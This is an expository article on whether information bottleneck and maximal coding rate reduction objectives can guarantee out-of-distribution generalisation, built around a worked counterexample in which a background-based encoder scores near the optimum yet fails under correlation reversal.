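# Can information-theoretic representation objectives guarantee out-of-distribution generalisation?

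## What a guarantee under distribution shift has to state

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a predictive model's ability to stay accurate on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. For example, a hospital may use a classifier trained on other hospitals' scans, or an ecologist may apply an image classifier to photographs from a camera site that was not in its training set. Error rates measured on the original data can then be a poor guide to error rates in use.

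Many classifiers first turn an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then predict the label from it. Some training objectives are designed to give the representation particular properties. The information bottleneck (IB) principle is to keep information about the label in the representation while minimising the information it retains about the input. Maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²) maximises the coding rate for all representations together minus the average rate within each class, where a coding rate is roughly the number of bits needed to record representations to a set precision. Both objectives favour representations that are compact and organised by class. Whether such representations are also reliable in new places depends on exactly what the guarantee states.

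### Encoder, head and environments

The encoder f maps an input X to a vector Z = f(X), the representation. The head g is the classifier that maps Z to a label, and the two together form the predictor h = g∘f. An environment e is one data distribution P_e over inputs and labels, such as one hospital or one camera site. Source environments supply the training data, and the target environment is where the model is in use. The error of a predictor in environment e is the probability of a wrong label there:

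L_e(h) = P_e(h(X) ≠ Y).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, in which we choose the predictor with the smallest average error on the source data. In practice, we usually minimise a smooth loss instead, because counting mistakes gives an optimiser no gradient to follow.

Unless stated otherwise, the head is fitted to the source data and then stays fixed. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives every encoder the best possible head for the source distributions, so a badly fitted head cannot explain a failure on the target.

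### From a sample to its own distribution

"Generalisation" can mean that performance carries over from a sample to the distribution it was drawn from, or that it carries over to a different distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) illustrates the difference with a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Testing the system on new United Nations documents measures the first kind of generalisation, and testing it on requests from ordinary users, which have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies, measures the second. Most theory that links compression to generalisation concerns the first kind and expresses its results in bits.

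The entropy of a random quantity A, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess. Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the drop in the entropy of A from learning B, where H(A|B) is the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and misreports the result 10% of the time. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A report from a friend who is wrong 90% of the time carries the same amount, because a listener who knows the error rate can reverse each report, but a listener who takes the reports at face value will be wrong 90% of the time.

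Suppose the input X is the tosses of two fair coins and the label Y is the first toss. A representation Z that records both tosses has I(X;Z) = 2 bits. One bit is about the label, and the other is the conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y), the information about the input that remains in Z once the label is known. Compressing Z to the first toss alone reduces I(X;Z|Y) to zero without making predictions of Y any worse.

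Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound in these terms. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, the gap between the expected loss and the training loss is at most of the order

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(f;D) + 1) / n],

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the training set. The term I(f;D) measures how much the learned encoder depends on the particular sample, and the bound needs it. Without it, an encoder could memorise the label of every training input, output that single label and so appear highly compressed, while its outputs on new inputs were arbitrary. Hafez-Kolahi and co-workers constructed a counterexample of this type, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, recount. The latter show that the number of bits it takes to write down the network's parameters bounds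 the missing term from above. They also propose a measure of complexity computed from the training run alone, and on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation error exceeds 0.9.

Even here the evidence is unsettled. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that estimates of the main factors in their bound predict the generalisation gap well in experiments, but *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) states that experiments have so far found no consistent relation between mutual information and generalisation error. Both may be true, because the bound includes a term for the encoder as well as the mutual information of the representation.

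The dispute matters less under distribution shift, because the expected loss in the bound is taken over the same distribution as the training examples. More data can make the sample match that distribution almost exactly, but the bound still doesn't limit the error at another hospital.

### The worst case over a family of environments

To pose the question about another distribution, one has to say which other distributions count. The usual formulation, which Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, adopt as their goal, takes a family 𝓔 of environments that includes the source environments, and looks for

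min over h of max over e in 𝓔 of L_e(h).

One picks the predictor whose largest error over the family is smallest. A guarantee is then an upper limit on that largest error.

Arjovsky gives a regression example, which uses squared error instead of error probability. X₁ is standard normal, the label is Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = βY + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Only β differs between environments. At β = 10, the best linear predictor is (X₁ + 10X₂)/101, with a mean squared error of about 0.01, whereas predicting from X₁ alone gives an error of 1. At β = −200, the same formula has an error of about 865, while the error from X₁ alone is still 1. Choosing the predictor with the lowest average error over environments with large positive β would favour the first predictor, but choosing the one with the lowest maximum error over all β rules it out.

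Arjovsky points out that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in other environments. An average over environments avoids this, but it requires a probability for each possible environment, which is seldom available. If the target environments came from the same pool as the source environments, only the average mattered, and nothing else were known, ERM would be essentially the best available method.

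Whether any guarantee is possible depends on the choice of family. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the family is unrestricted, then for any predictor h that a method returns, the family contains an environment in which the correct label of every input x is 1 − h(x), so h has an error of 1 there. Ahuja and colleagues use this argument to show that some assumption on the family is necessary. The argument still holds if the method compresses its representation, achieves a perfect coding score or trains on a million more source examples, because the environment with opposite labels need not be among the sources.

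A milder version leaves all training labels correct and varies only the labels of unseen inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that with n possible inputs, k labels and m observed inputs, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ labelling rules fit the observations, and at any unobserved input these rules split evenly over the k labels. For ten inputs, two labels and seven observations, eight rules remain, with four assigning each label to any given unseen input. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) applies one to the information bottleneck and concludes that the principle does not guarantee good performance away from the training set, because it does not constrain which models the learner may choose.

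Restricting the models is not enough by itself. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study learners that see the label of every input in a growing region and must recover the labelling rule everywhere, as when a model trains on five-digit addition and then has to add six-digit numbers. For any fixed number of regions, some way of dividing the inputs into seen and unseen makes the learner fail on some rule, even when the class of rules is small. A guarantee therefore has to specify both the class of rules and the division. Exact recovery on an infinite input space is a stricter standard than a low error rate, but they note that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty.

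### Kinds of shift

An environment's distribution factors as P_e(X,Y) = P_e(X) P_e(Y|X), where P_e(X) is how often each input occurs and P_e(Y|X) is how likely each label is given the input. Under covariate shift, P_e(X) changes and P_e(Y|X) stays the same, as when a clinic has older patients but the same relation between scan and diagnosis. Under concept shift, P_e(Y|X) changes, for instance because the clinic uses a different diagnostic threshold. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves the term "concept shift" for cases where the distribution of inputs stays fixed. It also adds a third kind, prior probability shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Other authors allow covariate and concept shift to occur together, and real shifts often mix them.

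Two further terms describe how much the input distribution has shifted. The support of a distribution is, informally, the set of values that can occur under it. Support overlap means that every value that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, possibly with a different probability. Ahuja and colleagues use the term for the stricter case of identical supports. The density ratio of an input is its target probability divided by its source probability. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that if this ratio is bounded, one can estimate target averages from a finite source sample by weighting each example by its ratio. An input that is a hundred times more common in the target gets a weight of 100, so a few such examples can dominate the estimate.

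Without support overlap, concept shift may not be well defined. If a source hospital treats only adults, its data distribution does not define the probability of disease given a child's scan, so there is nothing to compare with the target's probability. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values when the target has inputs outside the source's support.

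### Stable and environmental features

In photographs, cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape is a stable feature (also called "invariant"), meaning that its relationship with the label is the same in every environment considered. The background is an environmental feature (often called "spurious"), meaning that its relationship with the label can change between environments. The mismatch probability δ is the probability that the environmental feature disagrees with the label in a given environment.

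Suppose half of the photographs show cows, and δ is 0.1 in the source and 0.9 in the target. A change from δ to 1 − δ is called a correlation reversal.

| Photograph | Source probability | Target probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |
| Camel on sand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |
| Cow on sand | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Camel on grass | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |

All four kinds of photograph occur in both environments, so support overlap holds. A photograph's label also doesn't depend on the environment (a cow on sand is labelled "cow" in both), so this is pure covariate shift when the input is the whole photograph.

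If the encoder keeps only the background, the distribution of Z is the same in both environments, because sand makes up half of the photographs in each. But the probability of a cow given sand rises from 0.1 to 0.9. For this representation, the same change is therefore pure concept shift, and the error of a source head that predicts "camel" for sand rises from 10% to 90%. Encoding unlabelled target photographs would not reveal the shift. The kind of shift depends on what the encoder keeps, so a statement about the inputs may not hold for the representation.

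In this example the shape predicts the label perfectly and the background does not. Arjovsky observes that, in a similar case, ERM would learn to use the shape if it had unlimited data from a single environment. When data is limited, networks with more parameters than training examples may still rely on the background.

Trained models do show this sensitivity. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 animals in typical settings and in atypical ones, such as polar bears on grass. Its creators found that CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, classified the typical photographs decently but did significantly worse on the atypical ones. Waterbirds is a standard test built from composite images of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that CLIP,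 without any training on the Waterbirds images, reaches 74.5% accuracy on average but 51.3% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing between the two classes would reach 50%. CLIP's training used neither IB nor MCR², so these results don't show whether either objective would fix the problem.

### Four choices that make a claim testable

A guarantee for a representation objective has roughly this form: for every environment e in a stated family and every encoder f in a stated class that scores well enough on the objective, combining f with a head g obtained in a stated way gives error L_e(g∘f) of at most α. This form leaves four choices open, and two people who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about the claim because they have made those choices differently.

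A guarantee has to state which shifts it allows, including any limit on the density ratio. "Covariate shift with support overlap" admits the reversal in the table and far worse ones. When a reversal changes the probability of mismatched inputs from δ to 1 − δ, the density ratio on those inputs is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 9 for δ = 0.1 and 999 for δ = 0.001. A cap of 10 would allow the first and exclude the second. Zhou and colleagues point out that their negative results do not rule out guarantees that also limit this ratio.

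The guarantee has to state **which encoders are in the class**. The class may contain every function from inputs to unit-length vectors, only linear maps, or only the networks that a given architecture can express. The guarantee must hold for every high-scoring encoder in the class, so one that generalises badly refutes it, even if others with the same score generalise well. Restricting the architecture to exclude the bad encoder may save the claim, but the guarantee then depends partly on the architecture.

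A guarantee has to state **whether the head is refitted**. A new head fitted to the background representation with labelled target photographs would swap the two labels and bring the error back to 10%. So "the representation still separates the classes" is a much weaker guarantee than "the source classifier still works". Refitting also needs suitable data. In Zaazou and Thomas's hardest Waterbirds comparison, every training bird has its usual background. They leave out methods that retrain only the last layer, because earlier work had established that these methods fail without examples of birds on unusual backgrounds.

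A guarantee has to state which solutions it covers. A theorem about exact optima, the encoders that attain the highest possible score, need not apply to a network that scores slightly lower. A theorem about near-optima, which covers every encoder within some distance of the highest score, is closer to practice but harder to prove. A counterexample among near-optima shows that a high score is not sufficient for out-of-distribution generalisation, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, might never reach that encoder. Experiments on trained networks examine the solutions that training finds, but only for the datasets, architectures and random starting points that researchers have tried.

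## What compression and class-structure objectives reward

A guarantee has to hold for every high-scoring encoder, so we need to know what a good score implies. Two encoders get the same score if they agree on every quantity in the objective's formula, however much they differ in other ways.

The photographs of cows and camels, with a source mismatch probability of 0.1, give a test case.

### Label information at a price per bit

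The information bottleneck looks for an encoder that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z),

where β ≥ 0 is the price of each bit that the representation retains about the input. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, explain why a price is necessary: without one, copying the whole input into Z would always achieve the maximum. (Some papers multiply the other term by β, so that a large β means little compression.)

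An encoder that records only the shape retains 1 bit, all of it about the label, and scores 1 − β. Recording the background as well raises the retained information to 1.47 bits but adds nothing about the label, so the score falls to 1 − 1.47β. A constant representation scores 0. For any β between 0 and 1, the shape-only encoder scores highest of the three, so the penalty on retained information removes the background, as desired.

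That result depends on the shape predicting the label perfectly. Suppose vegetation partly hides the animals, so that the visible shape suggests the wrong label in 20% of photographs, independently of any mismatch in the background. A one-bit record of the shape then carries 0.28 bits about the label, while a one-bit record of the background carries 0.53, so the background encoder scores higher at every β. The formula measures information about the source labels, but it has no term for whether the recorded feature will have the same relationship to the label elsewhere.

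Mutual information also stays the same if we rename the codes, so an encoder can place cows and camels at neighbouring points or at opposite ends of the space without changing its IB score.

When the input determines the label exactly, adjusting the weight β is also a poor way to control the amount of compression. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* shows that varying β then fails to trace out the full trade-off between the information kept about the input and the information kept about the label.

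An encoder that outputs the label with probability p and a blank otherwise retains p bits, all about the label, and scores p(1 − β). The score is highest at p = 1 for every β below 1 and at p = 0 for every β above 1, so no value of β makes a moderate amount of compression the unique best choice.

### The bounds that networks optimise

For images, neither mutual information is practical to calculate exactly. Alemi and colleagues replace each with a bound that a network can estimate, and call the method the variational information bottleneck (VIB). The encoder turns each input into a mean and a covariance matrix, and draws Z at random from the Gaussian distribution they define. A decoder q(y|z), which serves as the head, then assigns a probability to each label. The network minimises the average over training examples of

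−log q(yᵢ|z) + β KL(p(z|xᵢ) ‖ r(z)).

The first term is the usual classification loss, and a low value guarantees that I(Z;Y) is high. In the second, r(z) is a fixed standard Gaussian, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average divergence is never smaller than I(X;Z), so keeping it low limits how much information Z keeps about X. The network can lower it by making the codes of different inputs overlap. Both bounds are for the distribution that the examples came from.

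Alemi and colleagues report a test error of 1.13% on the MNIST handwritten digits at β = 0.001, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rises steeply above about β = 0.01, because Z then holds less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between roughly 10 and 100 bits, so the most accurate networks may have kept far more information than the label required.

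Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, charge for the entropy of the representation instead. They minimise

H(Z) − β I(Z;Y),

with β now on the label term. Since I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), the two versions differ by H(Z|X), the randomness that the encoder adds. The original version gives credit for this randomness, whereas the deterministic version leads to an encoder that assigns each input to one code. It needs a discrete set of codes, because the entropy of a continuous variable can fall without limit.

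Their solution shows which inputs end up together. Each input x goes to the code z with the largest value of

log q(z) − β KL(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|z)).

The first term favours codes that many inputs already share, and the second favours codes whose label probabilities resemble those of x. Suppose two findings on a scan each indicate an 80% chance of disease at the source hospital. Merging them makes the representation smaller without reducing source accuracy. If, at the target hospital, one of them is usually a harmless scanner artefact, a new head could not distinguish them because the encoder has already erased the difference.

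Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) raise a similar objection to the information bottleneck in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*. They argue, without testing it, that keeping a minimal set of features for one labelling task sacrifices robustness and transferability, and they use this argument to motivate their alternative, MCR².

### Volume overall and volume within classes

Let the matrix Z hold m representations of dimension d as its columns, and let Z_y hold the m_y columns that belong to class y. The coding rate of the whole set at precision ε is

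R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d / mε²) ZZᵀ),

and the average rate within classes is

R_c(Z) = Σ_y (m_y / 2m) log det(I + (d / m_yε²) Z_yZ_yᵀ).

MCR² maximises R(Z) − R_c(Z). The determinant in the coding rate measures volume, and Yu and colleagues explain the rate as the number of balls of radius ε that fit into the space the vectors span. Raising R spreads the whole set out (expansion), while lowering R_c confines each class to a small region (compression). MCR² uses the coding rate rather than the more familiar entropy because entropy is not well defined for continuous vectors that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and the coding rate is easy to calculate from a finite sample.

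Longer vectors fill more volume, so the objective needs a fixed scale. A common choice is to give every representation length 1.

Zhou and colleagues rewrite the objective for a whole distribution. Let M_y be the average of zzᵀ over class y, a matrix that holds the average product of each pair of coordinates. This is the second moment of the class. With class probabilities p_y, M = Σ p_yM_y and a = d/ε², the score is

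J = ½ log det(I + aM) − ½ Σ_y p_y log det(I + aM_y).

Take two dimensions and a = 2, and place all cows at (1, 0) and all camels at (0, 1). The overall second moment is half the identity matrix, so the first determinant is 2 × 2 = 4 and the expansion term is ½ log 4 = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Each class lies along one direction, which gives a determinant of 3 × 1 = 3 and a compression term of ½ log 3 ≈ 0.549. The score is therefore

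log 2 − ½ log 3 ≈ 0.144,

in natural logarithms. Zhou and colleagues prove that no unit-length representation of two equally common classes can score higher in this setting, and that the maximum requires each class to occupy one line, with the two lines at right angles. Doubling the length of every vector would raise the score to 0.511 without changing a single angle, hence the constraint on length.

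If the two classes sit at single points separated by an angle θ, the score is ½ log(1 + sin²θ/3). It is 0.077 at 45° and zero at both 0°, where the classes coincide, and 180°, where they are as far apart as possible. The score is zero at 180° because z and −z have the same product zzᵀ, so both classes have the same second moment and the expansion and compression terms cancel. These terms also cancel if each class spreads evenly over both axes.

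### Compactness that leaves room for the background

With more dimensions available, a class can be compressed without shrinking to a point. Yu and colleagues show that, when the space is large enough and the precision fine enough, the best representation puts the classes in orthogonal subspaces and lets each class fill as many dimensions as its subspace allows. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the representations of each class spanned more than ten dimensions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists diversity as an aim of the method, along with separation between classes and compression within them.

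The effect on irrelevant detail is easiest to see in four dimensions. The table gives the information quantities and the MCR² score for three encoders of the animal photographs. The precision is ε² = 0.5, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

| What the encoder records | I(Z;Y), bits | I(X;Z), bits | MCR² score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, in two orthogonal directions | 1 | 1 | 0.511 |
| Shape, in two opposite directions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
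| Shape and background, in four orthogonal directions | 1 | 1.47 | 0.517 |

The information bottleneck penalises an encoder for keeping the 0.47 bits of background detail, whereas MCR² scores it slightly higher for keeping them, because they add diversity within each class. At the coarser precision ε² = 1, the order reverses, with the shape-only encoder scoring 0.294 and the encoder with both features scoring 0.281. The user's choice of ε² therefore determines whether the highest-scoring of these encoders includes the background.

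### Layers and geometry

Researchers have also used coding rates to design networks. Zhou and colleagues recount that Chan and co-workers (2022) derived ReduNet by unfolding the optimisation of MCR² into layers, so an input passing through the network undergoes successive steps of the optimisation. CRATE (2024), a version of the Transformer, uses a related objective that also favours sparse representations, in which most coordinates are zero. Its attention layers compress representations, and the layers that follow make them sparse. These derivations explain what each layer computes, but they don't add information about other environments to the objective.

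Ordinary training can produce a related geometry without any coding-rate term. In neural collapse, which Papyan and co-workers reported in 2020, the last-layer representations of the training examples in each class converge to the class mean. The angles between class means become equal and as wide as possible (180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten), and the head's weight vectors line up with these means.

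In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that the best solutions for both architectures are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. The result covers training with a penalty on large weights and either cross-entropy or squared-error loss. Their proof reduces a very deep network to a model in which the last-layer representations are free variables. Because the proof needs only minimal assumptions about the data, the final geometry is weak evidence of which features the network used. If each kind of animal always appeared against its own background in the training photographs, a network could collapse the classes using either the animal or the background.

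Some collapsed representations also score poorly on MCR². For two classes, cross-entropy leads to opposite class means, an arrangement with an MCR² score of zero, while squared error with no constant term in the head leads to orthogonal means, which MCR² rewards. Experiments are needed to determine whether collapsed representations transfer well to new data.

### Encoders that the score cannot tell apart

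According to Zhou and colleagues, MCR² is limited because two encoders get the same score whenever they give every class the same second moment, even if the full distributions of their representations differ.

An encoder could place cows on grass at (1, 0), cows on sand at (−1, 0), camels on sand at (0, 1) and camels on grass at (0, −1). Each animal still occupies one line and the lines are orthogonal, so in the two-dimensional example the score remains at its maximum of 0.144. On each line, the sign now records the background. An unrestricted head can still identify the animal, but no straight line separates the two classes, so a linear head will get at least one of the four kinds of photograph wrong. How useful an optimal score is therefore depends on the type of head as well as the encoder.

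Some encoders have the opposite problem, scoring zero even though they separate the classes well. Suppose the inputs of one class are a mirror image of the other's, with x in one class as likely as −x in the other, and the encoder is odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x). Zhou and colleagues prove that the two classes' representations then have equal second moments, so the coding score is zero whatever the class frequencies or coding precision. Their example uses two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and an encoder that rescales each input to length 1. A linear head has an error of Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the centres lie three standard deviations from the origin, the error is about 0.13%, yet the coding score is still zero. An encoder that isn't odd can avoid the problem, so the result doesn't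 limit all networks.

An encoder can therefore score low and still predict accurately, and encoders that use the background in several different ways can all score high. The IB and MCR² formulas average only over the source data and include no target distribution, and an encoder that relies on the background can come close to the best MCR² score and then fail when the correlation between background and label reverses.

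### Why compression seemed likely to help

The argument for compression is that inputs contain much detail irrelevant to the label, and a representation without it gives the head fewer accidental patterns to fit. Alemi and colleagues point out that an earlier method required the user to specify which aspects of the input to ignore, whereas theirs can discover irrelevant parts automatically. Those parts are irrelevant to the source labels, which is the right criterion for discarding noise but may not be for a background that helps prediction in one environment and misleads it in another.

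Experiments suggest that these objectives improve robustness to some disturbances. Alemi and colleagues report that VIB networks resist adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, better than deterministic networks do. They attribute this to the network mapping each image to a spread of codes, which makes a small change less likely to affect the output. Yu and colleagues randomly corrupted some of the CIFAR-10 training labels. With 10% corrupted, MCR² reached 91.16% accuracy and cross-entropy training 90.91%; with half corrupted, the figures were 84.30% and 60.37%. Yu and colleagues say that the reason for this large advantage remains open. Neither experiment reverses the relationship between a feature and the correct label.

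Researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary networks compress their inputs. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the information in the layers of small networks and described two phases of training, in which the layers first gain information about the label and then lose information about the input. They linked the second phase to generalisation. Saxe and co-workers replied in 2018 that the loss of information depended largely on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. They found this loss with saturating functions such as tanh but not with the widely used rectified linear units, and they found that networks could generalise without it.

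*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows theoretically that if a network makes no errors, all of its layers must retain the full information about the label, so successive layers cannot discard some of it to achieve greater compression. According to the paper, compression may still improve generalisation or robustness to adversarial inputs.

The mathematical support is firmer, but it concerns the step from a sample to its own distribution. Xu and Raginsky's 2017 bound, as Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, states it, limits the expected gap between test and training loss to

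√[2R² I(W;D) / n],

where W is the learned parameters, D is the training set of n examples and R describes how widely the loss can vary. For error rates, R can be ½. If the parameters carry 1,000 nats of information about 50,000 examples (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the expected gap is at most 10 percentage points. Four times as many examples with the same amount of information would halve it.

I(W;D) measures how much information the parameters contain about the particular training set, while the information bottleneck limits how much information Z contains about an input. A small I(X;Z) does not by itself make I(W;D) small, so Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound has a separate term for the encoder.

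In these bounds, I(W;D) can be very large or even infinite for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks. Earlier researchers handled this by adding imaginary noise to the parameters in the proof while leaving the training unchanged. Partohaghighi lets the size and direction of that noise depend on the past course of training, which adds terms to the bound. The test sample still comes from the same distribution as the training sample.

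Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, make the same assumption when they review bounds of this kind. The review also covers prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should include the correct one with a chosen probability. For these, the test distribution can differ from the distributions of the calibration examples, and the guarantee weakens as the distance between them grows, whereas the bounds based on I(W;D) have no term for this distance.

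## Testing an objective on one stable and one environmental feature

Zhou and colleagues find a counterexample to a general guarantee for MCR² in a model with only four possible inputs. The model is small enough that both the score and the error have exact formulas.

### Four possible inputs

The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input X = (C, S) consists of two binary features. The stable feature C always equals Y, so it determines the label by itself. The environmental feature S disagrees with Y with probability δ, whichever value Y takes. Environments differ only in δ. The two matched inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), each have probability (1 − δ)/2, and the two mismatched inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), each have probability δ/2. In the animal photographs, C is the shape and S is the background.

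The model makes no assumption about what causes what. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) had already used similar two-bit inputs to test a method that compares several training environments.

Zhou and colleagues allow any encoder that maps the four inputs to vectors of length 1 in the plane. The C-encoder outputs (1, 0) when C = 0 and (0, 1) when C = 1, and the S-encoder does the same with S. Both use the same two codes, so they differ only in which feature they encode. The same head works with both encoders and predicts 1 when the second coordinate is larger.

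### The best possible MCR² score

For two equally common classes, the score defined in the previous section becomes

J = ½ log det(I + aM) − ¼ log det(I + aM₀) − ¼ log det(I + aM₁),

where M₀ and M₁ are the second moments of the classes, M is their average, and a = 2/ε², so a larger a means finer coding.

Every vector has length 1, so the two eigenvalues of each second moment are non-negative and add up to 1. They measure how much of the set lies along each of two perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues are λ and 1 − λ, the determinant is

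(1 + aλ)(1 + a(1 − λ)) = 1 + a + a²λ(1 − λ).

This is largest, at (1 + a/2)², when the vectors spread equally over both directions (λ = ½). It is smallest, at 1 + a, when they all lie along one direction (λ = 0 or 1). The highest conceivable score combines the largest determinant for the whole set with the smallest for each class:

J* = log(1 + a/2) − ½ log(1 + a).

An encoder reaches the bound J* only if each class occupies one line and the two lines are perpendicular. The C-encoder meets both conditions in every environment, so J* is attainable. At a = 2, J* is 0.1438.

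### The score and error of the S-encoder

When Y = 0, the S-encoder outputs (1, 0) with probability 1 − δ and (0, 1) with probability δ. When Y = 1, these probabilities swap. The second moments are therefore diagonal matrices, with entries (1 − δ, δ) for one class and (δ, 1 − δ) for the other, and their average is half the identity matrix. The expansion term is at its maximum, as it is for the C-encoder. The only loss is in the compression term, where each class has the determinant 1 + a + a²δ(1 − δ) instead of 1 + a. The S-encoder's score is thus below J* by

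½ log(1 + a²δ(1 − δ)/(1 + a)).

If S agrees with Y more than half the time in the source data, the best head predicts that Y equals S. Changing its prediction for one of the two codes would raise the source error to 50%, and changing both would raise it to 1 − δ. This head is wrong exactly when S and Y disagree, so its error in any environment equals that environment's δ. The table gives the results at a = 2.

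| Source δ | S-encoder's MCR² score | Share of the optimum | Source error | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0872 | 61% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.1373 | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1432 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Reversing the correlation replaces δ with 1 − δ, which leaves the product δ(1 − δ) unchanged. The S-encoder's score therefore stays the same, even though its error rises from 1% to 99% when δ = 0.01. The reversal swaps the two classes' second moments, and the formula gives the same result whichever class has which. The classes are as easy to tell apart as before, but the source head now mislabels nearly every input.

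The table also shows that as the background becomes more reliable in the source data, the S-encoder scores closer to the optimum, and its head is wrong more often after the correlation reverses.

### Exact optima and near-optima

Zhou and colleagues prove three results about this model. The results differ in which inputs the sources contain and how close to optimal the encoder must be.

| Source δ | Inputs in source and target | Encoder's score | Target error |
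|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No input in common | Exactly J* | Can be 100% |
| Small but above zero | The same four | Close to J* | Can be close to 100% |
| Above zero | The same four | Exactly J* | 0% with an unrestricted head |

If δ = 0 in every source environment, S always equals C there, so both encoders give the same output on all source data and both score exactly J*. In a target with δ = 1, the S-encoder's head is always wrong. An exact optimum can therefore fail completely even when a perfect stable feature is available. However, the sources contain only matched inputs and the target contains only mismatched ones. Any objective that depends only on an encoder's outputs on the source data would score the two encoders equally, so this failure is not specific to MCR².

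The case with noise is more informative, because every target input can also occur in the sources. Choose a coding precision, a number of source environments, a weight for each of them and a tolerance η above zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that there are then source environments and a target environment, all with the same four inputs, in which the S-encoder scores within η of J* and its source-optimal head has a target error of at least 1 − η. The proof uses the formula for the gap, which is never more than

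a²δ_max / (2(1 + a)),

where δ_max is the largest mismatch probability among the sources. It is enough to make δ_max small and to set the target's mismatch probability to 1 − δ_max. For a = 2, three sources and η = 0.01, their recipe gives source mismatch probabilities of about 0.0017, 0.0033 and 0.005. The S-encoder is then within about 0.0033 of the optimum, and its target error is 99.5%.

Because the tolerance is chosen before the environment, no tolerance is strict enough for every environment in the family. A strict tolerance can still help in a particular environment. At δ = 0.01 and a = 2, the S-encoder falls 0.0066 short of the optimum, so a tolerance of 0.005 would exclude it. Someone who knew that the background was misleading in at least 1% of source photographs could set such a tolerance, but the family in the theorem has no lower limit on how often the background is misleading.

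The user also has to fix the precision before seeing the environments. For a given δ, the gap grows without limit as a increases, because finer coding needs a longer code for the few members of a class that lie off its main direction. If the user could choose the precision after seeing δ, a fine enough setting would always produce a large gap between these two encoders. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Yu and colleagues, with 128 dimensions and ε² = 0.5, corresponds to a = 256. With that value and δ = 0.01, the C-encoder would score 2.09 and the S-encoder 1.46, a gap of 30% instead of 5%. At the same precision, a rarer mismatch narrows the gap again, to 0.013 at δ = 0.0001.

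The source and target can have the same possible inputs and still differ greatly. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a guarantee for rules that depend on few features, provided that the source and target overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the rule uses. In the binary model, a rule based on C and a rule based on S each use one feature, so preferring rules with fewer features does not favour either. The overlap, calculated by adding up the smaller of the source and target probabilities for each input, is also only 2δ, or 2% for a reversal at δ = 0.01.

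### Why exact optima are safe when every input occurs

The last row of the table is a positive result, Proposition B.1 in Zhou and colleagues. It requires δ to be strictly between 0 and 1 in every source environment. Mismatched inputs are then rare but still count towards the second moments, so placing one of them off its class's line lowers the encoder's score. An encoder that scores exactly J* must therefore place all inputs of a class on one line, where the length constraint allows only two positions, v and −v. The lines for the two classes are at right angles, so they share none of these positions and no cow has the same code as a camel.

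A head that can assign any label to any code then makes no errors on the sources. All four inputs occur in the sources, so a source-optimal head must classify all four correctly, and it remains correct for any δ in the target.

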